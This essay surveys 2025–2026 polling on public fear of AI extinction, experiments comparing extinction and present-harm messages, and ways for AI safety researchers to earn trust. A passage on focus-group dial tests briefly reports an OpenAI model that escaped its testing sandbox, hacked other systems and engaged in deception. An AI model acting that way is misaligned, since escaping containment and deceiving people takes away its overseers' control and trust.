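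Because the question says "could potentially", someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might reasonably say she is somewhat concerned. Two other polls from the same weeks asked people how large the danger is. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, taken on 9–13 October, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Politico's online poll of 2,064 adults, taken on 13–15 September, offered more levels of risk to choose from. In that poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

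In the three polls, 38%, 33% and 37% of respondents gave the most serious answers (counting Politico's top two grades together). The questions differ too much for the similarity to mean much, but about a third of Americans seem to take extinction from AI seriously. Roughly another third accept that it could happen.

The timing probably raised all these numbers a little. Politico conducted its poll as current and former employees of Anthropic were warning that AI could kill everyone, and Quinnipiac interviewed people after news about rogue AI agents.

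Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24–28 September, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The figures were 63% and 2% in a February survey by Pew Research Center, which also let people say they were not sure, as 16% did (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

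Roser, writing for the research site Our World in Data, checked whether the gloom depends on how pollsters phrase the question. He compared five American surveys from 2026:

- Pew, 3,488 adults in June
- Gallup, 3,270 in May
- Quinnipiac, 1,397 in March
- Annenberg, 1,320 in June and July
- Ipsos, 2,545 in October

In every poll, more people were negative than positive. The wording mostly affected how many people took a middle position. Pew offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, and 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. Quinnipiac made people choose between harm and good, and 55% chose harm while 34% chose good.

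All five surveys used probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random. Roser left out opt-in polls, which anyone can sign up to answer. In an example he gives, one opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found 3% when it put the same question to a random sample. This is a reason to be wary when an online poll finds a small percentage of people with extreme opinions. Politico's finding that 17% think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity may partly reflect this problem.

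### How strongly they feel

People with strong feelings about AI are mostly against it. In a poll reported by The Pulse of NH, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. Fox News surveyed 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 and found that 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years.

But the same people are divided about whether AI is good for them personally. In the October poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, while 50% said it was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. Someone who finds a chatbot useful at work can still want the industry regulated, but is less likely to want it shut down than someone who gets nothing from it.

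Extinction was also the least common of the AI worries covered in the October poll. Of the adults polled, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions and 54% that inequality would grow, compared with 33% for extinction. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, similarly, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. Finding out whether campaigners should therefore talk about jobs rather than extinction would take experiments with messages, not just polls like these.

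### Why so few would change their vote

In Quinnipiac's autumn poll, 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that 3% of voters in NBC News's October poll named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. Together, the polls suggest that at least 70 of the 73 worried people in every hundred would put another issue first. This estimate is rough because Quinnipiac polled all adults, not just voters, and concern about data centres differs from concern about extinction, but correcting for these differences would not plausibly raise the 3% to 30%.

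Even voters who rank AI first may not change their votes. They would do so only if the candidates disagree about AI and they would otherwise have chosen the one whose position on AI they oppose. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans in November's midterm elections opposed having a new data centre in their area, yet they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

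This is consistent with the exit polls, which can ask about "factors" one at a time, so a voter can call everything on the list a major factor. NBC's and CBS's polls both found that more than half of voters called AI data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and Reason concluded that it had been a data centre election after all. But about nine in ten voters said the same of government corruption, and about as many said it of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). When CBS asked voters to pick one issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. AP's *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington* reports that before the election about eight in ten voters put the economy or the cost of living among their top issues, and about two-thirds put healthcare and the war in Iran there.

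Reason fairly replies that 3% is a real rise, because nobody would have named data centres in 2024, and that the figure understates how much data centres matter. People dislike them chiefly because they expect higher electricity bills, which pollsters count under the cost of living. This does little for anyone campaigning about superintelligence, though, because lower bills would satisfy voters who are angry about electricity prices.

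AI also ranked low outside the United States, at least in 2025, when the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries. The foundation is a non-profit that wants the public to care about AI risk, so it had no reason to play down AI's importance, which makes the result more believable.

Reports of a fall in concern about loss of control, from 67% to 36%, deserve more suspicion, because asking two different questions can easily produce such a drop. For example, 67% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos in August 2025 that AI would have consequences beyond our control (reported in Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*). Thirteen months later, 33% told Quinnipiac that they feared autonomous agents more than human misuse. Those figures would look like a collapse in worry if plotted on one graph, but only the second question made people choose between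 two dangers.

Pollsters who repeated the same question found no comparable collapse. The share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points to 55% in the year to March 2026, according to *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026). It was 53% in September. The 67% and 36% figures are evidence of a trend only if similar samples were asked the same question.

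### Who worries most

Democrats now worry about AI more than Republicans do, a reversal from 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). In 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Republican concern peaked at 59% in 2023 and has since fallen to 49%, while Democratic concern has risen to 56%. The national figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023, so it doesn't show the shift between parties.

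The gap is small on questions about jobs and general concern but much larger on questions about regulation. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that the gap is also large on how serious the risks are.

| Share who say that... | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will mean fewer jobs | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 75% | 68% |
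| they are more concerned than excited | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 56% | 49% |
| AI is bad for society | ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | 63% | 47% |
| AI brings a high risk of human extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | 40% | 24% |
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, in Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% |
| they oppose a new data centre in their community | ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | 81% | 58% |
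| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% |
| Washington does too little to regulate AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | 80% | 54% |

One likely reason for the gap is party cues, which are signals from a party's leaders about which side of an issue its supporters should take. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence in September. Pew found that since 2023, concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen 14 points among conservative Republicans, but barely changed among moderates in both parties. Committed partisans following their leaders would produce this pattern, though a survey cannot prove that this is the cause.

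The partisan gap over the pace of AI may have opened quickly. In a poll at the turn of May and June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points in September, though some of the increase surely comes from differences in the pollsters' methods. The gap matters for building a cross-political coalition because the majority of Republicans who want AI to slow down is no longer large.

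Young adults are more negative about AI than older adults. In the October poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that young adults' concern is rising. Fox News found that women are more likely than men to want slower AI development, and that women's worry had grown by nine points in two years.

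Two poll results give no sign that fear of AI is concentrated among people with the least money. Fox found that 49% of voters earning $50,000 or more expected AI to widen the income gap, compared with 37% of those earning less. The October poll found similar majorities at every income level on the risk of greater inequality.

A Gallup study found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more afraid of the future, a pattern Gallup named the "Paradox of the Worried West" (reported in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, Gault, 2026). Using AI probably doesn't explain this fear, because Americans who use AI heavily are less negative about it than those who don't use it. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 34% of heavy users in the United States were negative about AI's effects, compared with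 46% of non-users. The explanation is probably something else about rich countries, perhaps the number of office jobs they have to lose.

Worry about AI's effect on jobs extends beyond rich countries. In a Pew survey of 37 countries, more people expected AI to cause job losses than growth (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

### AI beside war, disease and extinction in general

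Americans have been about as worried about other catastrophic risks as about AI. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, about eight in ten told Pew that infectious disease was a major threat to the country, and nearly three-quarters said the same about the spread of nuclear weapons. Pew did not ask about human survival, so these results do not show that people feared infectious disease more than they now fear AI. Percentages in the seventies are still ordinary when a pollster raises a frightening subject.

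Few catastrophic risks have ever ranked high when people had to name their own priorities. War did in 1959, when most Americans put it first, but concern about it faded quickly over the next six years. AI has never come near that level, and if it did, as some campaigners hope, the concern might not last.

People also think about extinction differently from most researchers who study it. In 2019 the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranked them in that order, but most thought going from no catastrophe to 80% dead was a worse step than going from 80% dead to everyone dead. Many philosophers who work on existential risk think the second step is worse because it also prevents all future generations from existing. Participants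 moved towards the philosophers' answer when told that survivors would have a very long and very good future. So people may support a policy against extinction mainly to save those now alive, whom such a policy would usually protect too.

### Polls that campaigners pay for

Campaign groups commission many polls, and the results are often less skewed than a sceptic would expect. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter rules, had YouGov survey 1,001 American voters. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. Nearly three years later YouGov asked a similar question in its own regular polling, and 71% said AI was moving too fast, so the earlier majority was not a product of the poll's sponsorship. If the two questions are comparable, the majority also existed before most of the public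 campaigning, so campaigners can't easily claim to have created it.

A sponsor has more influence over which question people hear. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. When Politico's pollsters offered a choice between pausing and carrying on, 48% chose to pause and 31% to carry on. The Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options, and 47% wanted companies to slow down, while only 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

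Support for a pause thus ranges from 30% to nearly two-thirds. Many people will support a pause when it is the only cautious option offered, but prefer something milder when that is available. Changes in opinion over time do not explain the range, because the highest figure is the oldest and worry has, if anything, grown since. A commissioned poll can show that a demand does not repel people, but not that they prefer it to the alternatives or would still support it after hearing opponents' advertisements.

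Claims about which party gains from the issue need the same caution. Climate Power, a campaign group, said after the midterms that a Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The questions and respondents differed, so both results may be accurate, but Climate Power, unlike AP-NORC, has an interest in persuading candidates to talk about data centres.

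The best polling evidence for a particular policy comes from Quinnipiac University, which was not campaigning for it. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, 86% said yes and 9% were opposed.

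## Should campaigners speak of extinction or of present harms?

Campaigners who fear superintelligence disagree about what to tell the public first. Some lead with extinction, since that is what they are trying to prevent. Others would lead with present harms, meaning those that people already see or expect soon, such as lost jobs or danger to children. Extinction was the least common worry about AI in the polls, but a third of Americans take it seriously, and a campaign needs far fewer people than that.

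An earlier version of the dispute was between two groups of experts. In 2023 an editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday because AI was already doing harm. A reply, *Big bang, low bar*, argued that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention. The newer dispute is mostly about how to say that AI could kill everyone, among people who already agree that it could.

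### Why extinction might be hard to hear

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make the fullest case for starting with present harms. They accept that AI could cause extinction, but they think three years of prominent warnings have failed to build a movement because people avoid thoughts of death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers that have no link to their own lives. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which ran the five-country survey of attitudes to AI.

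The claim about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death cause anxiety and that people cope by defending their self-esteem and their culture's beliefs. If the theory is right, a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, would catch people's attention but make most of them dismiss it.

Psychologists have had trouble reproducing the theory's main effect. In the standard experiment, some participants write about their own death while others do a neutral task, and everyone then rates an essay for or against their country. The theory predicts that people who have thought about death will favour the patriotic essay more strongly. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports a set of failed attempts to find such effects. *Are we truly special and unique?* (Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia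 and colleagues, 2019) repeated a 2001 experiment with 128 volunteers and also found no sign of an effect. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) pooled 64 results on a related claim, that thinking about death makes people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, but estimates corrected for signs of selective publication or flexible analysis ranged from −0.36 to 0.15.

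Even a solid effect on essay ratings wouldn't show that people ignore warnings about AI, and the best example in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that they don't. In August 2025, newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Worldwide searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply, as did searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed low through years of warnings, but the story about Raine was also a reminder of death, and people searched for it anyway.

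The claim about growth rests on firmer evidence. People underestimate anything that keeps doubling. One grain on the first square of a chessboard, doubled on each square after it, becomes more than nine quintillion grains on the last. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that found this bias in highly educated people, even those who knew about it. The bias could well make readers dismiss *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development. But listeners can grasp many warnings about extinction without thinking about exponential growth, including the warning that companies are building something they may not be able to control.

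The claim about personal relevance draws on the self-reference effect, a standard finding in memory research that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but any parent can imagine losing a child. The finding is sound, but remembering a message doesn't mean someone will call a senator about it. The authors call their use of such theories "inferential" because they had no experiments testing the theories on messages about AI.

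### What 1,063 Americans chose

Their stronger evidence is a test of actual messages. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They weighted the answers to match the country by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

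Each person therefore saw 60 messages in all (15 × 4), so each of the 18 came up about 3.3 times per person and about 3,540 times in the whole sample. A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. A message picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 700 times would score 500 ÷ 3,540, or about 0.14. A message picked as best and worst equally often would score zero.

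Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about existential risk had the lowest. The three messages about children also did well and scored about the same, so the subject probably mattered more than the wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Those about inequality and mental health did badly, though the mental health average rises to zero without one message, an anecdote about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real.

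The paper's summary puts extinction last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The theme of weapons of mass destruction appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest people. It ranked in the middle despite being about mass death, which is one more reason to doubt that thoughts of death put people off. Extinction may have scored badly because it seemed remote or unlikely.

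A test of this kind ranks messages against one another but can't show whether any of them moves people to act. Each question makes people pick one best and one worst message, so the scores average about zero however persuasive the messages are. The jobs message could have ranked first without moving anyone, even as all 18 messages could have been effective. The researchers had no comparison group that saw no messages, and they asked people to judge messages rather than to do anything. Their focus groups also give a specific reason to doubt the jobs message. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

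People also misjudge which messages will persuade them. For *Tell don't ask* (2026), Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters worked with the protest group Extinction Rebellion to test Facebook advertisements for local climate events on more than 350,000 users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Some advertisements politely invited people to come and others urgently told them to. According to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026), people said they preferred the polite version, but the urgent one worked better.

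A message that most people find unconvincing could still recruit the few who will give years to a cause, and Trippenbach and colleagues concede that early warnings of extinction recruited such people to AI safety. They looked for likely activists in a separate analysis of Seismic's survey, which used 15 questions about attitudes to sort people in the five countries into 20 groups. They recommend two in particular. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot, protest more than average and fear for their jobs. "World Guardians" are slightly older, vote reliably and feel safe in their own jobs, but are almost twice as likely as others to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. World Guardians may well be more open to talk of catastrophe than the average American who took the message test.

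### Experiments that ask people to act

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* describes its plan to split a sample into eight groups, have them consider different harms from AI, and see who would then sign a petition or join a campaign. The main weakness identified in the plan was that a message that works in an experiment may not work outside it.

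The trial involved 3,467 British adults in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur who wants campaigners to start with present harms, reports the results on an index of willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, lost jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. This is better evidence than the American ranking because participants were randomly assigned texts to read, so differences between the groups should come from the texts rather than the readers.

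The index's top score is exactly 100, however, which suggests that the researchers scaled the other scores against it. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. Signatures on a real petition for AI regulation would bear more directly on the dispute, and over a quarter of all participants had signed one by the end, but the essay doesn't report whether people who read about the environment signed more often than people who read about extinction.

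Extinction came last in both experiments, which used different methods in different countries. That is the best evidence for starting with something else, but the experiments agree much less about what that should be. Jobs came first in the United States, where environmental harm wasn't among the six themes, but far behind environmental harm in Britain. How much people worry about a harm is also a poor guide to what to start with. In Seismic's survey, 60% of people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, yet in the British trial harm to relationships moved people less than lost jobs did.

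The essay also reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. However, PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online but doesn’t always inspire people to sign* describes a study of 24,785 Change.org petitions in which outrage helped posts about a petition to spread but didn't always bring signatures.

Extinction may score low because a story in which everyone dies has nobody to rescue and gives the listener nothing to do. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits this explanation to Trippenbach and colleagues. Their own argument is about personal relevance, but the explanation credited to them may be better. If it is right, campaigners could fix the problem by giving people something useful to do while still talking about extinction.

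The essay also cites evidence from outside experiments. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition takes much less time than marching. PauseAI UK also organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns on AI's existing harms, and says the two groups turned out in equal numbers. Present harms did not draw a big crowd that day either.

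Other petitions can support the opposite case. Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, which asks Congress for a binding AI safety law, has 29,455 signatures. Anyone online can sign it, so its total is weak evidence of how persuasive it is. The Pennsylvania petition reached a much larger share of the people it was aimed at. Care2 launched its petition after the Anthropic employees' warnings in September 2026. Both message experiments came before those warnings, so extinction might score better if researchers repeated the experiments now.

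### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other worries?

People who work on problems such as biased algorithms have a different complaint, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short summaries about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not tone.

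Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale among 3,000 Americans in February 2024 and by 0.25 points among 4,800 Americans that June. The headlines did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In February they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points, but the June experiment gave only weak support for this effect.

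The result that best supports the critics came from a May 2024 experiment with 3,000 people, half of them British. Readers of extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and testing that many is likely to produce some effects by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). There was no drop in the larger June experiment.

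So a campaigner can probably mention extinction without making her listeners care less about deepfakes. The experiments measured people's beliefs after they read five headlines once, which is much less exposure than years of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants about signing a petition, but their article focuses on beliefs.

Governments and funders may behave differently from individuals, because ministers have limited time for bills and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on AI that seems human, notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

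*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also doubts that institutions are distracted. One version of the complaint is that warnings about extinction make AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and leads to more harm. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. This fits events after 2022 well but earlier events less well, since fear of superintelligence was one of the motives for founding OpenAI.

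### An hour of plain warnings at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of an audience that heard the full argument for extinction risk, which neither message experiment gave its participants. At the event, held at Harvard on 11 March 2026, Soares, MIRI's president, summarised his book for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, for example that language models learn from human writing and so may be better able to understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

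Before and after the event, people chose one of seven bands for the probability that AI will cause extinction, or permanently and severely disempower humanity, if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which the study reports as a rise from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because the middle bands are 20 percentage points wide and the median could move only in large jumps. The average estimate rose by six points. Of the 89 people whose two surveys the researchers could match, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

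| Knew about the argument beforehand | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' views changed most, and none of them became less worried. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that blunt talk of death makes people reject a message. But people who can't bear such talk were unlikely to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 people already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

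Other features of the study probably make the result look stronger than it is. About 180 people attended and 129 took the first survey, but 40 of those have no matching second survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed. People who had just listened to Soares for an hour may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously, and he was also an author of the study. There was no comparison audience that heard an hour-long talk about lost jobs. Kestin and Soares also measured what people believed that evening, not what they did in the following weeks. Their study is decent evidence that the plain argument can persuade newcomers who have chosen to listen to it, but most voters will hear a campaign's message for only a few seconds, without having asked to.

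### The case for saying extinction plainly

Honesty is the simplest argument for naming extinction. A campaigner who is motivated by worry about superintelligence but talks to parents only about chatbots is hiding her reasons, and parents who find out may feel used. She can honestly start with chatbots as long as she also cares about the harm they do and is open about her worry about superintelligence.

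*Feel powerless about AI risk?*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds a practical reason for candour. The organisation wants the issue to matter more to the many people who are already worried. It urges readers to tell friends, relatives and colleagues what worries them, because people judge which views are sensible partly by listening to smart people they trust. If everyone who feared extinction talked about something more popular instead, the fear would still seem eccentric. Message tests don't measure this effect, because they record how people react to a claim now, not how they would react after hearing it from several people they know.

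Some campaigners are trying to make the claim familiar in this way. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a gathering in Berkeley where people who usually make videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on warning their followers about rogue AI. Talk of extinction can also persuade legislators. ControlAI used it to win over more than a hundred British parliamentarians.

The other main argument is that a campaign about present harms could win its demands without slowing the development of superintelligence. Workers who fear for their jobs may want retraining or better unemployment pay, and parents who fear chatbots may want age limits. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that such a campaign could stall at parental controls and content warnings, which would calm the public without giving regulators any new ability to deal with larger risks. The 1963 treaty had a similar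 result, as it kept fallout out of milk but did not get rid of the bombs.

They argue that campaigners should choose demands that address both present harms and catastrophic risks. Outrage over suicides could produce laws that require safety tests before a product's release, mandate independent audits, make developers legally liable and protect whistleblowers. These laws would also help with catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into a lasting cause called "the environment", though they offer the comparison as a guide to thinking, not a prediction.

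How much such laws would help against catastrophic risks depends on which tests they require. A test of whether a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself doesn't show whether the underlying model could help someone make a virus or could escape its developer's control. An inspector with the legal power to demand answers would be useful for both kinds of test, but that power would do little against catastrophic risks until someone wrote tests for those risks and made the tests mandatory.

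*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The campaign for it drew on the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram. The act became a broad system of regulation that ministers keep extending, most recently to AI chatbots, but it has grown from one kind of online harm to others much like it. The essay acknowledges that the overlap between such laws and the rules needed for the most advanced AI is the least proven part of its argument.

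Much of the disagreement about messages is therefore a disagreement about policy. Someone who thinks independent testing and audits would make AI safe enough can build support for them by talking about jobs and children, and loses little by starting there. MIRI wants a worldwide shutdown, and it is hard to see how a campaign about chatbots would lead to that. People who had never heard the argument that AI could cause extinction would find the demand absurd. MIRI therefore almost has to speak plainly about extinction, even if that message ranks last in every test.

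### Putting both in one message

Campaigners who don't want a shutdown could still use both subjects, and the order seems to matter. In July and August 2026 a research firm played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story in favour of safety rules worked with every group. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its "sandbox" (a closed environment for testing), hacked others and engaged in deception. It turned to future catastrophes only after that.

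This evidence is weak, since focus groups are small and dial ratings measure whether people like what they hear, not whether they will act on it. But the example in the middle of the story addresses a weakness of extinction messages. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of examples. A real case of a model breaking out of its test environment gives people a small example of lost control. Job losses do not, so a speaker who goes straight from jobs to extinction asks her audience to take the connection on trust.

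Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that climate campaigners made a global problem tangible by tying it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. That connection was easier to make than the one for AI, because cars that pollute a street also warm the planet, and taking some off the road helps with both. More capable AI may likewise threaten both jobs and human control, but a law that compensates workers does not restrain the AI. A campaign that opens with jobs therefore needs a demand that would also restrain the most powerful systems. Independent safety standards for AI companies, which most Americans already support, would partly do that.

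## How can researchers earn the trust of people outside their circles?

Most people can't check a claim about superintelligence, so they have to decide whether to believe the person making it. Parents who hear a researcher speak at a school meeting will ask themselves whether she knows her subject, whether she is honest and whether she is on their side. Psychologists divide trust in much the same way. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* (2026) describes a large planned American experiment that scores scientists on competence, integrity, openness and benevolence. Competence corresponds to knowing the subject, and integrity and openness correspond to honesty. Benevolence is close to being on someone's side, although a scientist can wish a conservative well and still vote against the policies he wants.

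### Why knowledge is not enough

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede et al., 2025) found that people around the world have moderately high trust in scientists. But in the United States, trust depends on politics. In *Explaining polarized trust in scientists*, Altenmüller et al. (2024) argue that people trust scientists whose politics seem to match their own. If Americans see most scientists as liberal, that would explain why liberals trust them and conservatives don't, even if both think scientists know their subjects.

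Short messages don't seem to raise conservatives' trust in scientists. In *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA*, Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2025) surveyed 7,800 Americans and found that liberals trusted most kinds of scientist more than conservatives did. They also tested five short messages meant to raise conservatives' trust, and none worked. Some showed how scientific results fitted conservative beliefs and others featured conservative scientists, according to CIDRAP's *US political conservatives have deep, unbudging suspicion of science, survey suggests*. In the University of Amsterdam's *Conservative Americans consistently distrust science* (2025), Rutjens concludes that scientists need stronger methods that show people what science can do for them "here and now". He may be right, but the failure of five short messages doesn't show that a longer effort would work.

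AI safety researchers also have the problem that few people have heard of them. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI risk, told Transformer that the usual response outside Silicon Valley and Washington is "Who are you guys?" The field's history also invites suspicion, because people worried about AI risk helped found OpenAI and Anthropic. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". A listener who learns this history can accept that safety researchers understand AI and still wonder whose interests they serve.

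Scientists may lose some trust by campaigning. The megastudy's plan cites an experiment by Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland (2020), in which people trusted climate scientists less after reading that individuals or governments needed to act differently on the climate. A researcher who only describes a danger avoids that loss, but this doesn't help researchers who want to campaign.

### Long conversations without judgement

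Deep canvassing is the method with the strongest experimental support. A canvasser knocks on a door, asks for the voter's opinion, listens without criticising it and exchanges relevant personal stories with the voter.

Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested a conversation of about ten minutes with voters in Miami, where campaigners feared a backlash against a new law that protected transgender people from discrimination. Canvassers told voters that they might have to vote on the law, asked what they thought of it and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked voters about a time when other people had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to relate that experience to some of what transgender people go through. At the end, they asked whether the conversation had changed the voters' minds.

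To measure the effect, Broockman and Kalla recruited 1,825 registered voters for what looked like an unrelated series of online surveys. They randomly assigned half to the conversation about transgender people and half to a conversation about recycling, then followed the 501 who came to the door. Those who had talked about transgender people rated them about ten points more warmly on a "feeling thermometer", a standard survey scale, than the recycling group did. By comparison, Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The difference was still there three months later and appeared among both Democrats and Republicans.

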